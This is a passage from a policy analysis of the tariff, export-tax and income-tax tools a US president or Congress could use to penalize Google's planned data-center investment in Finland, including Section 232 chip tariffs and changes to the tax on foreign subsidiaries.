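Trump could charge companies for sending chips to Finland instead of blocking the shipments. Chips are one of the largest costs of an AI data center, so a high enough charge could work much like the "tremendous tax" he promised. He already has a 25% tariff on certain AI chips. He imposed it in January 2026 without a vote in Congress, using Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

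The current tariff would not apply to Google's Finnish project, because chips for Finland can fly there directly from Taiwan without entering the United States. A charge on chips leaving the United States would face the Constitution's ban on export taxes. For sales to China, Trump got around both problems by having Nvidia bring its chips into the United States first and pay the tariff on entry. He could try the same method for chips going to Finland, but it would be easier to challenge than the China arrangement.

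### How Section 232 works

The Commerce Secretary investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, and has 270 days to report to the president. If the secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and another 15 days to act. He can negotiate with the countries that sell the product, or "adjust" imports with tariffs or quotas. Congress set no maximum tariff rate and no end date. It also told officials to treat the country's economic welfare, including employment, as part of national security. Trump's argument about jobs is therefore relevant here in a way that it isn't under export control law.

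Courts have accepted Section 232 tariffs for decades. The Supreme Court upheld President Ford's oil import fees in 1976, and that decision still stands after *Learning Resources*. The Federal Circuit has since given presidents more discretion. In 2020 it rejected an argument that Congress had delegated too much power to the president. In 2021 it upheld Trump's doubling of the tariff on Turkish steel, although he had ordered it after the original deadlines. In 2023 it upheld his extension of the steel tariffs to products such as nails. Judges also rarely question the finding that imports threaten national security.

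But the action has to adjust imports. In the Ford case, the Supreme Court warned that it was not approving every measure with even a remote effect on imports. An order taxing Google's construction in Finland would fail that test because Google would not be importing anything. Trump would have to apply the charge to chips or servers entering the United States.

### The January 2026 tariff

The Commerce Department sent Trump its report on semiconductors on December 22, 2025. Trump summarized the findings in his January 14 proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. The department had not released the report itself, according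 to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's analysis, *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

The Commerce Secretary recommended two phases. Trump would begin with trade negotiations and a tariff on a "very narrow category" of chips. After the negotiations, he would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

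The narrow tariff is 25% of the goods' value and took effect on January 15. It applies to a chip, or a server or part containing one, only if the chip falls within one of two bands. Each band combines total processing performance (TPP), the measure that export controls also use, with the speed of the chip's connection to its memory:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
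- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The Section 232 tariff covers very few chips. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names two of them, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Does the tariff apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
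| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Google Ironwood | 37,000 | 7,400 | No |

The tariff does not cover the B200 and Ironwood, though they are newer and faster than the two chips it does cover. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) described the bands as a way of taxing AI chips without taxing laptops. The bands do that, but one from 20,800 to 21,100 looks more like a description of a single product. The Commerce Department had just opened the way for sales of the two covered chips to China, and the tariff seems designed to collect money on them.

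Trump also exempted chips for several US uses, including data centers, repairs, research, startups and government. The data center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. In *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the law firm White & Case interprets the tariff as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. That is nearly right, but an established company that installed H200s in a 50-megawatt data center in Ohio might have to pay the tariff.

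### Two shipments to Finland

Suppose Google orders 10,000 H200s for a data center in Finland at $30,000 each, or $300 million in all. If the chips ship directly from Taiwan to Finland, Google owes the US government nothing, because nobody has imported them into the United States.

Now suppose Google has a company in Texas build the chips into servers first. The importer would pay 25% of $300 million, or $75 million. The exemption for data centers would not apply, since it covers only those in the United States. Importers who re-export goods can usually claim a refund, called drawback, of up to 99% of the tariff, which here would be $74.25 million. But Trump ruled out drawback for this tariff, so the government would keep the full $75 million.

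Chips can also pass through the United States tariff-free. The tariff applies only to goods "entered for consumption", meaning goods an importer has brought into the American market. Chips don't enter that market if an airline moves them through Alaska under customs supervision, or if a shipper stores them in a bonded warehouse and then sends them abroad.

| Route for $300 million of H200s | Tariff | Refund on re-export | Final cost |
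|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Finland | None | None | $0 |
| Through a US bonded warehouse to Finland | None | None | $0 |
| Through a Texas server factory to Finland | $75 million | None | $75 million |
| The same route, if Trump allowed drawback | $75 million | $74.25 million | $750,000 |
| Taiwan to a 200-megawatt AI data center in Ohio | None | None | $0 |

Google might avoid the tariff even on the Texas route, because Trump left in place customs rules that sometimes allow duty-free temporary imports for processing or testing. Otherwise, Google could have the servers built in Taiwan or Mexico and shipped from there. The Texas factory would lose the work, and the data center would still be built in Finland. With Ironwood or B200 chips, the tariff would be zero on every route.

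### The second phase

By early December 2026, Trump had not imposed the broader tariffs, but his administration was working on them. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a report that the new tariffs might include servers and that the data center exemption might end. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay the tariffs and that others should expect to (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). On December 4, after a groundbreaking for a TSMC plant in Arizona, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs as high as 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

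Trump had ordered the Commerce Secretary to update him by July 1 on the market for chips in American data centers, so he could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan reported in late August that nobody had published the update. The Secretary may still have delivered it on time, since Trump had not promised to release it.

No court appears to have ruled on the chip tariff. Few companies pay it, and those that do depend on the same government for export licenses. Broader tariffs would lead more companies to sue, but the government could rely on a Commerce Department finding that already covers semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products made from chips. The Federal Circuit's decisions on steel would support expanding the tariff without a new investigation.

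A tariff on chips makes data centers in the United States more expensive but doesn't affect those abroad, which is a problem for Trump's data center plan. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculated that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the exemption, but the narrow performance bands must explain part of it. If Trump widened the bands and ended the exemption, most of those imports could become taxable.

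The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Amazon, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building a data center in the United States. This implies that chips and servers make up about 62% of the cost. A $10 billion data center in Ohio would then cost $11.56 billion. If the same data center cost $10 billion in Finland, building it there would save $1.56 billion.

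CCIA put the loss to the country at about $180 billion a year, twice its June estimate, partly because companies now plan to build more. As a lobby group, CCIA has reason to choose high figures, and its estimate depends on how many projects companies would cancel. The loss itself is harder to dispute than its size. Before the tariff existed, the economist Philip Luck wrote in CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that chips are more than half the cost of an AI server and that American data center companies had no domestic source for the main ones.

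### Taking away the exemption

Trump could still use the tariff to penalize building overseas by keeping the exemption for companies that build data centers only in the United States and denying it to those that also build abroad. Google would then pay the tariff on chips for its American data centers, though still not on chips for its data centers in Finland.

Suppose Trump first extended the tariff to the chips Google uses, and Google imported $20 billion of chips and servers a year for its American data centers. Losing the exemption would cost Google $5 billion a year, several times the €1.3 billion that a one-time 10% tax on the whole Finnish investment would raise. Google might well give up the Finnish sites to keep the exemption.

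Companies already expect their tariff treatment to depend on where they invest. Lutnick's plan would spare chipmakers that produce in the United States, and Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* describes a trade agreement that offers Taiwan preferential treatment tied to expanding American production. The government would argue that a penalty for building data centers abroad follows the same approach.

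However, a TSMC factory in Arizona reduces the reliance on imported chips that the Commerce Department found to be a threat. Canceling a Google data center in Finland would not reduce that reliance, and moving the project to Ohio would increase it. A court could therefore decide that the data center condition has too little to do with imports. But courts have deferred heavily to presidents under Section 232, so a challenge could go either way.

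### The government's share of chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, which the company had designed to stay within earlier export limits. The administration reversed itself about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

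A company would have owed $150 million on $1 billion of sales. But no law set the rate, and Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. China discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

Trump raised the share to 25% in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, and this time the government collected it through a tariff. The Commerce Department's January licensing policy required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they could go to China. Trump proclaimed the tariff the next day, and it applied when the chips entered the country for testing. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the government routed the chips through the United States to collect its money.

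A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that few H200s had reached China (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Sales then grew, and the Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on them would have been about $600 million.

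Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping the chips. She gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The rules remain in place, though Nvidia expected no further sales under them.

### Why the Constitution forbids export taxes

The Export Clause in Article I says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern states, which sold tobacco and rice overseas, wanted this protection because they feared a northern majority in Congress would tax their trade. The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so even a new statute could not authorize an export tax.

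The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the company had shipped products to its foreign subsidiaries and insured the shipments with foreign insurers. A federal tax applied to such insurance whether or not the goods were exports. The government accepted that taxing the insurance amounted to taxing the goods, but argued that the clause should allow a general tax that does not single out exports. The Court disagreed 6–2, holding that Congress may not tax goods on their way out of the country, even if it taxes other goods in the same way.

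Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Court considered a charge of 0.125% on the value of cargo passing through American ports, or $1,250 on a $1 million shipment. The government called it a fee for maintaining harbors. All nine justices held that exporters did not owe it, because a fee has to match the service that the payer receives, and the value of a ship's cargo is a poor measure of how much the ship uses a harbor.

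By that standard, a 15% charge on chip exports is clearly a tax. The charge on the $300 million order for Finland would be $45 million, which is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a license.

But the clause protects only goods exported "from any State". An H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China was never exported from an American state, so the government could argue that the August 2025 arrangement fell outside the clause. It could make the same argument if Trump charged Google for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Finland.

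The H200 tariff raises a closer question, because those chips do leave from the United States. The government would argue that it taxes them as imports, before they are exported. The Court has long allowed taxes on goods before their export begins, as long as the tax does not depend on the goods being exports. The H200 tariff comes close to depending on that, since the rate is zero for a chip going to a large data center in Ohio and 25% for one going to China. The government could answer that a few domestic buyers, such as the owner of a small data center, also have to pay. Nvidia would have a serious case if it sued, but it would be challenging the terms under which it was allowed to sell the chips to China.

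### License fees and voluntary payments

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban applies whether the chips ship from Taiwan or the United States.

The government could defend the 15% share by saying that the companies were paying for sales they had made, not for their applications. That would be convincing if the Commerce Department had first granted the licenses without conditions. But if the companies had to agree to the payment to get the licenses, the payment was connected, in any ordinary sense, with the consideration of their applications.

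The government's other defense is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to the deal. Anyone may give money to the Treasury, and a true gift is neither a tax nor a fee. The payment was voluntary if the companies would have received the licenses without paying. Otherwise, they were in much the same position as the shoe company, which could have avoided the harbor charge by not exporting shoes. The Supreme Court did not treat the shoe company's decision to export as consent to the charge.

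An older case, *Clapp v. United States* (1954), more closely resembles the export fees on AI chips. The Court of Claims ordered the government to return money it had demanded for approving the sale of ships to foreign buyers. No statute authorized the charge, and an official could not create that authority by getting the owner to agree.

The defense would therefore probably fail in court, but a court may never rule on it. A company that has received a valuable license has little reason to sue, and competitors and ordinary taxpayers would struggle to show that the deal harmed them enough to bring a case. Companies generally have six years to seek refunds in the Court of Federal Claims, so Nvidia or AMD could wait until Trump has left office and then ask for any money they paid in 2025.

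### Copying the China method for Finland

Trump could tax the Finnish project through its chips by copying his approach to the H200. The Commerce Department would require a license to send advanced chips to Finland, and the license would require the chips to pass through the United States first. Trump would then widen the tariff's performance bands to include the chips Google uses, while keeping the exemption for American data centers.

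If Google spent €6 billion of its €13 billion on these chips, the 25% tariff would cost it €1.5 billion, slightly more than a 10% tax on the whole project. Both steps could take effect within weeks, without a vote in Congress. This is the closest Trump could come to the tax he described using his existing powers over chips.

It would also be a use of Section 232 that is unusually open to legal challenge, because the chips would enter the United States only on the orders of the government that then called their import a threat. For sales to China, officials could at least say that they needed to check what a rival was buying. They would struggle to explain why Google's own chips need a laboratory test in the United States before Google may use them in Finland. Without a good explanation, the detour would look like a way to collect an export tax or a license fee. Google would have strong arguments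 under the bans on both, and more reason to make them than Nvidia had, since it would be paying to do something it can do today without a license.

### Other tariff laws

Three other laws let the government impose tariffs, but each responds to a condition abroad or in the balance of payments.

| Law | What triggers it | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | Serious balance-of-payments problems | Tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, unless Congress extends them |
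| Section 301 of the same act | A foreign government's unfair policies that burden US commerce | Tariffs on that country's goods, or fees and restrictions on its services |
| Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 | A foreign country's discrimination against US commerce | Tariffs of up to 50% on that country's goods |

Section 122 applies only to imports, so it does not cover money that Google sends to Finland. That money counts in the balance of payments, as overseas investment did under Johnson's limits, but one company's investment is not a national payments problem.

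Section 301 is the most active of these laws. In November 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies' policies on manufacturing capacity were unreasonable. The European Union faces a proposed tariff ceiling of 15%. No tariffs from the proposal are in effect yet, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027 (Newsroom America, 2026, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies*). According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (An, 2026), the proposal excludes semiconductors and other goods already subject to Section 232.

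To use Section 301 over data centers, the Trade Representative would have to find fault with a Finnish policy, such as subsidies that drew Google there. The usual response would be a tariff on Finnish goods such as paper and machinery, which Google does not sell. Section 301 also allows fees on a country's services, which could apply to a Finnish data center that serves American customers, since it exports a service to them. But the Finnish sites would presumably serve mostly Europeans, and the fee would not apply to that business.

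Section 338 fits no better. For it to apply, Finland would have to be treating American companies worse than those of other countries, but it has agreed to let an American company invest €13 billion. No president used Section 338 to impose a tariff for more than 90 years after Congress passed it.

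## Higher income tax on profits from foreign data centers

The United States already taxes profits from American companies' data centers abroad, so Trump could ask Congress to raise that tax instead of creating a new one. The simplest change would be a higher rate. Google would pay very little more on its project in Finland, though, because Finland taxes the profit first, the United States gives Google credit for most of that tax, and Google's Finnish company reports little profit.

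Congress could raise Google's tax far more by barring it from deducting the cost of its foreign buildings and servers. Over the life of the project, losing those deductions could cost Google more than a 10% tax on construction would. The Treasury Department cannot make this change by regulation.

### The minimum tax on foreign subsidiaries

Until 2017, the United States usually taxed a foreign subsidiary's profits only when the subsidiary paid them to its American parent as dividends. Since then, the parent has had to report most of these profits every year, even if the subsidiary keeps the money. The rule covers foreign companies that are more than half owned by American shareholders who each hold at least 10%.

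Congress called this income GILTI, for global intangible low-taxed income. In the 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, it renamed the income "net CFC tested income" (a CFC is a controlled foreign corporation) and changed the terms from 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes To International Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) sets out the main changes:

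| Rule | 2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the income that the parent may deduct | 50% | 40% |
| US rate after the deduction | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Share of foreign tax that counts toward the credit | 80% | 90% |
| Yearly return on buildings and equipment abroad that is exempt | 10% of their value | None |

The 12.6% rate is the ordinary 21% corporate rate applied to the remaining 60% of the income.

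A foreign tax credit reduces the US tax itself, so it is worth more than a deduction of the same size. But it cannot exceed the US tax on the foreign income, and companies cannot save unused credits from this minimum tax for another year.

Companies can, however, pool foreign tax credits across their subsidiaries. *How Does the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Change US International Taxation?*, a Tax Policy Center report (Brosy 2026), describes a company with two subsidiaries that each earn $1,000. One pays $50 in foreign tax, which by itself would leave the parent owing $81 in US tax. The other pays $200, which produces $54 more credit than is needed to offset the US tax on its income. The parent uses the extra $54 to reduce its US tax to $27.

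### The exemption for buildings and equipment

Before 2026, companies had a reason to own property abroad because the minimum tax exempted income equal to 10% of the property's value. *New Rules For FDII & GILTI Take Effect*, a guide by the accounting firm GBQ, gives the example of a subsidiary with 100 of income and 250 of tangible property. The old law exempted 25 of the income, so the parent would have owed 7.9 on the remaining 75 before credits. Under the new law, it owes 12.6 on the full 100.

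The exemption could be worth more to Google than the whole US tax on its Finnish profits. If the old rules still applied, €13 billion of new buildings and servers would exempt €1.3 billion of foreign profit a year. At the old 10.5% rate, that would save Google up to €137 million a year if it had enough lightly taxed profit in other countries to use the exemption. The saving would shrink as the equipment lost value.

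Brosy estimates the effective tax rate on an investment in Finland that barely breaks even. For a company that could use all its credits, the rate was −5.7% under the 2025 rules, so the tax system subsidized the investment. The rate is now 13.3%. Congress therefore removed a reason to build abroad in July 2025, 16 months before Trump's threat.

### Faster write-offs at home

A company that buys servers for a data center in Ohio can deduct their full cost in the first year, and the 2025 law made this permanent. Equipment can account for up to 70% of a data center's cost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026), by two tax consultants. The company usually has to write off the building over 39 years. Congress also allowed immediate write-offs for some new factories, but a data center probably doesn't qualify because it makes no physical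 goods.

Companies cannot use the immediate write-off for property they use mainly outside the United States. They must spread the cost evenly, generally over five years for computers and 40 for buildings. For $100 million of servers, the deductions would be:

| Year | Servers in Ohio | Servers in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 2 to 5 | None | $20 million a year |
| 6 | None | $10 million |

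The total deductions are the same, but a deduction is worth more the earlier the company takes it. At a 7% discount rate, the Finnish deductions have a first-year value of about $85 million. At the 12.6% tax rate, the delay costs the company about $1.9 million, or less if foreign tax credits would have covered the US tax anyway.

The first-year difference is much larger. If Google put €6 billion of chips in Ohio, it could cut its US tax that year by €1.26 billion. In Finland it could deduct only €600 million that year, saving at most €76 million.

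Google would also pay a lower rate if it served foreign customers from Ohio. Companies can deduct about a third of their income from exports, including many services, which reduces the US rate on that income to 14%. On $100 of profit from European customers, Google would owe $14 in federal tax if it earned the profit in Ohio and $20 in Finnish tax if it earned it in Finland.

Brosy's model combines these rules. It gives one effective rate for a profitable investment, which matters most for choosing a location, and another for an investment that just breaks even:

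| Investment | Profitable | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| United States, domestic customers | 18.7% | 10.3% |
| United States, foreign customers | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| Finland, spare credits unused | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| Finland, spare credits used elsewhere | 14.2% | 13.3% |

The United States therefore has a tax advantage of roughly two to five percentage points for serving European customers. These figures are calculated, not measured from what companies did, and they assume different mixes of property in the two countries. The American rate on a profitable investment in equipment alone is 11.4% when it serves foreign customers, so the advantage may be somewhat larger for a data center full of servers.

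### 100 of profit in Finland

Finland's corporate tax rate is 20%. Its parliament voted on November 6, 2026 to cut the rate to 18% for accounting periods ending in 2027 or later, and the president is expected to sign the law by the end of the year (PwC's *Finnish corporate income tax rate to be reduced to 18%* (2026)).

Suppose Google's Finnish subsidiary earns 100 before tax and pays Finland 20. Under current US law:

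1. The American parent reports the full 100, including the 20 that went to Finland.
2. It deducts 40%, leaving 60.
3. The US tax on 60 at 21% is 12.6.
4. The parent can claim 90% of the Finnish tax, or 18, as a credit. It needs only 12.6, so it owes the United States nothing.

If Congress removed the 40% deduction, the US tax before credits would be 21. The credit of 18 would leave 3 to pay.

If Congress kept the deduction but denied the credit, Google would normally subtract the Finnish tax as an expense. It would report 80, deduct 40% of that, and owe 21% of the remaining 48, which is 10.1. If Congress removed both the deduction and the credit, Google would owe 21% of 80, or 16.8.

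| US rules | US tax, Finnish rate 20% | Total tax | US tax, Finnish rate 18% | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 0 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| No deduction | 3 | 23 | 4.8 | 22.8 |
| No credit | 10.1 | 30.1 | 10.3 | 28.3 |
| Neither | 16.8 | 36.8 | 17.2 | 35.2 |

Under current law, a company owes no US tax on this income once its foreign rate reaches 14%. Without the deduction, that threshold would rise to about 23.3%. Google would then pay Finland 2 less because of Finland's tax cut but pay the United States 1.8 more, so most of the benefit would go to the United States.

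Congress would also have to restrict the high-tax exception. Greenback's *GILTI High-Tax Exception Under NCTI* explains that companies can choose to exclude income from the minimum tax if a foreign country taxed it at an effective rate above 18.9%. Google might therefore exclude its Finnish profit and avoid every increase in the table at a Finnish rate of 20%, but generally could not at 18%.

The effective rate can differ from the official rate because the two countries measure profit differently. Suppose €100 million of servers earn €40 million in their first year before depreciation. Finland normally lets companies write off up to 25% a year, so the taxable profit there is €15 million and the tax is €3 million. Under the slower US schedule, the profit is €30 million, so the effective Finnish rate is 10%. Even under current law, Google would owe about €1.1 million in US tax after the credit,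 unless it had spare credits from another country.

### Little profit to tax

Google runs its Finnish data centers through a company called Tuike Finland, which refuses all interview requests, according to *Mikä on Tuike Finland?* (Huoviala, 2026). Scoris' company registry page, *Tuike Finland Oy*, lists revenue of €452.7 million in 2024 and a net profit of €12.2 million.

Multinationals often pay a subsidiary like this on a cost-plus basis, meaning that other companies in the group cover its costs and add a small markup. The profit from advertising or cloud customers is reported elsewhere in the group. Tuike's accounts are consistent with this arrangement but do not prove it.

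Based on the 2024 figures, removing the 40% deduction would cost Google about €460,000 a year. Removing the credit as well would raise the cost to about €2.6 million a year. At that pace, the United States would need 500 years to collect the €1.3 billion that a 10% tax on the new Finnish investment would raise.

The new sites will be larger, so the 2024 profit may be a poor guide to theirs. *Datakeskusten faktat ja fiktiot* (Pervilä and Kangasharju, 2026), a University of Helsinki report, puts Google's investment in its existing Hamina data center at about €4.5 billion. Tuike's net profit reached €32.6 million in 2022. If €13 billion of new sites earned profit in the same proportion to investment, they would make about €94 million a year. With neither the deduction nor the credit, the United States would collect about €20 million of that, which is still small compared with the cost of building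 the sites.

A higher rate would raise more revenue from profits that Google books in other countries. Ireland, for example, taxes large multinationals at 15%, which is enough to eliminate the US tax today. Without the 40% deduction, Google would owe the United States $7.50 on each $100 of Irish profit. But it would owe this whether or not it built anything in Finland, so the tax would give it little reason to cancel the project.

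Congress could instead set a special rate for data center profits. Google would then have a reason to make Tuike's markup even smaller. Tax rules limit this by requiring related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, but a range of prices is usually acceptable. If the Internal Revenue Service insisted on a higher markup, Finland would tax the additional profit first.

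### Taxing the costs instead

Congress could avoid the problem of small profits by denying deductions for costs. If it denied all depreciation on foreign data centers, Google's taxable foreign income would eventually be €13 billion higher. At 12.6%, the extra income tax would be about €1.6 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for a 10% construction tax. Without the 40% deduction, the extra income tax would be €2.7 billion. Google could reduce its income tax with spare foreign tax credits, and much of the tax on the buildings would be paid over decades.

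Congress could also stop American companies from deducting what they pay foreign subsidiaries for data center services. If Google's US parent paid all of Tuike's €452.7 million in revenue, losing that deduction would cost it about €95 million a year. The effect would be smaller if an Irish company in the group paid the bill.

The base erosion and anti-abuse tax (BEAT) already works somewhat like this. It is a 10.5% alternative tax on large companies that make substantial deductible payments to foreign affiliates. Congress could write a stricter version for data centers, although Google might avoid it by renting from an unrelated Finnish owner.

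Courts generally allow Congress to grant or withhold deductions as it chooses, so these changes would probably be lawful. The changes would also make the income tax work much like a separate tax on construction, but with more complicated calculations.

### What the Treasury could do alone

The Treasury can write the rules needed to apply the tax code and has to fill gaps that Congress left. Under the 2025 law, for instance, certain expenses reduce the foreign income used to calculate the credit limit only if they are "directly allocable" to that income, but Congress did not define the phrase. In September 2026 the Treasury proposed a definition that leaves out general overhead and most legal and accounting costs, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Allocation and Apportionment of Foreign Source Deductions* (2026).

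That definition helps companies, because a stricter one would assign more of a parent's overhead to its foreign income and lower the limit on its credits. For each additional $10 of overhead assigned to foreign income, a company already at the limit would owe $2.10 more in US tax. But a stricter definition would affect manufacturers and drug companies as well as data center owners, and a court could reject it. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

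The Treasury could also try to withdraw the exclusion for highly taxed income, because it created the current election by regulation in 2020. It would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments first. Withdrawal would usually add no tax on Google's Finnish profit, since the credit would still cover the 12.6%.

The Treasury cannot change the most important numbers, because Congress wrote the 21% rate, the 40% deduction and the 90% credit into the statute. Congress also prohibited the Treasury from counting interest and research costs against this foreign income when calculating the credit limit. The Treasury could not simply assign data centers a longer depreciation period either, because in 1988 Congress took away its general power to set those periods.

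The president has one power to raise income tax rates on his own. Section 891 of the tax code lets him double certain US rates for a foreign country's citizens and companies if that country imposes discriminatory or extraterritorial taxes on Americans. No president appears to have used it. It would not fit here, because Finland taxes Google under its ordinary rules and the doubled rates would not apply to Google's American parent.

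### The treaty with Finland and the global minimum tax

The US-Finland tax treaty, signed in 1989 and amended in 2006, lets the United States tax its own companies but commits it to giving them credit for Finnish income tax, within the limits of US law. Congress can adjust those limits without abandoning the general principle. Reducing the credit from 90% to 80% would be easier to defend than denying it completely for one industry.

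The treaty would probably not protect Google in an American court. When a statute and a treaty conflict, US courts apply the later one if Congress made its intention clear. Finland could protest or end the treaty, which also limits Finnish tax on dividends paid to American parent companies.

Under the global minimum tax, many countries agreed to make large multinationals pay at least 15% wherever they operate. In January 2026, the participating countries exempted American groups from the two taxes that let one country tax a group's lightly taxed profits in another. EY (2026) notes that American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes, which countries charge on profits earned within their own borders. Finland wrote the exemption into law in March (KPMG's *Finland* (2026)).

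Finland can therefore still top up Google's Finnish tax to 15%, but this would rarely raise the tax on a data center. The formula exempts profit equal to at least 5% of the value of tangible property, so €1 billion of buildings and servers would exempt at least €50 million of profit, several times what Tuike earned in 2024.

The arrangement does not stop Congress from raising US tax on foreign profits. But other countries accepted it partly because the United States has its own minimum tax and gives credit for their top-up taxes, so denying the credit could lead them to reopen the deal. A tax increase would also be awkward for the administration, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had welcomed the exemption as protection from "extraterritorial overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*), and the same companies would pay Washington more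 on the same foreign profits.

### How much taxes affect where companies build

Economists have found that companies invest less in countries with higher taxes, but the size of the effect varies. Lars Feld and Jost Heckemeyer's *FDI and Taxation* (2011) compared 704 estimates from 45 studies. In the median estimate, a tax increase of one percentage point reduced foreign investment by about 2.5%.

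In the Finnish example, removing the 40% deduction would raise the total rate by three points and reduce investment by about 7.5%. Denying the credit would raise the rate by ten points and reduce investment by about 25%. These estimates of lost investment are probably too high for data centers. Most of the studies look at one country raising its tax, which companies can avoid by investing next door. Google could not avoid a US tax on all foreign data centers by moving from Finland to Sweden. Many of the studies also measure flows of money, which include purchases of existing companies, rather than new construction.

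Michael Devereux and Rachel Griffith studied a choice closer to Google's in *Taxes and the Location of Production* (1998). They used data on American multinationals that could export to Europe or produce in Britain, France or Germany. Taxes affected which European country the companies chose, but did not significantly affect whether they produced in Europe at all. Companies that need to be near European customers may behave the same way with data centers, although the study is old and covered manufacturers.

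More recent evidence comes from the 2017 tax law. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (2024), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, used corporate tax records to compare companies whose taxes changed by different amounts. Companies with the average tax change increased domestic investment by about 20% relative to companies with no change. Companies with stronger incentives to invest abroad, partly because of the exemption that Congress has since repealed, also increased foreign investment substantially.

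But those foreign incentives also increased investment in the United States. Mihir Desai, Fritz Foley and James Hines had found a similar pattern in *Domestic Effects of the Foreign Activities of US Multinationals* (2009). They used economic growth in the countries where each company already operated to isolate changes in its foreign business. When foreign investment grew by 10%, domestic investment grew by about 2.6%.

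If data centers follow this pattern, a tax that stopped Google from building in Finland could also reduce what it builds in the United States. Google might earn less from European AI customers and so have less reason to expand the American data centers that train its models. But the tax could also lead Google to build more at home for training, since it can move training to Ohio more easily than a service that has to run near its users.

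Google's investment in Finland suggests that it will tolerate small tax increases. In July 2026 Finland moved data centers to a higher electricity tax rate. Pervilä and Kangasharju estimate that this costs an 80-megawatt operator, roughly the size of Google's Hamina site, about €15 million a year. That is more than the €8.9 million in corporate tax that Google's subsidiary paid in 2022. Google announced the €13 billion investment two months after the increase, though it may have expected a planned Finnish subsidy that could offset much of the added tax. Google (2026) also said it chose northern Finland for the existing power grid and nearby carbon-free energy, which a US income tax would not change.

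## A new tax, passed by Congress, on building data centers abroad

Google's profits in Finland are small, so Congress could instead tax what the company spends on the buildings and servers. A 10% tax on the €13 billion project would come to €1.3 billion. This excise tax would match Trump's words better than anything he could do alone. Courts would very probably uphold it, because Congress has wide power to tax what American companies do anywhere in the world.

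Passing the tax would be much harder. Republicans have only weeks left in control of Congress, and the data center taxes that Democrats have proposed fall mainly on data centers in the United States. No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill for Trump's tax in the two weeks after he announced it. Google could avoid a tax on building data centers abroad by renting them instead, unless Congress taxed renting too.

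### The Interest Equalization Tax

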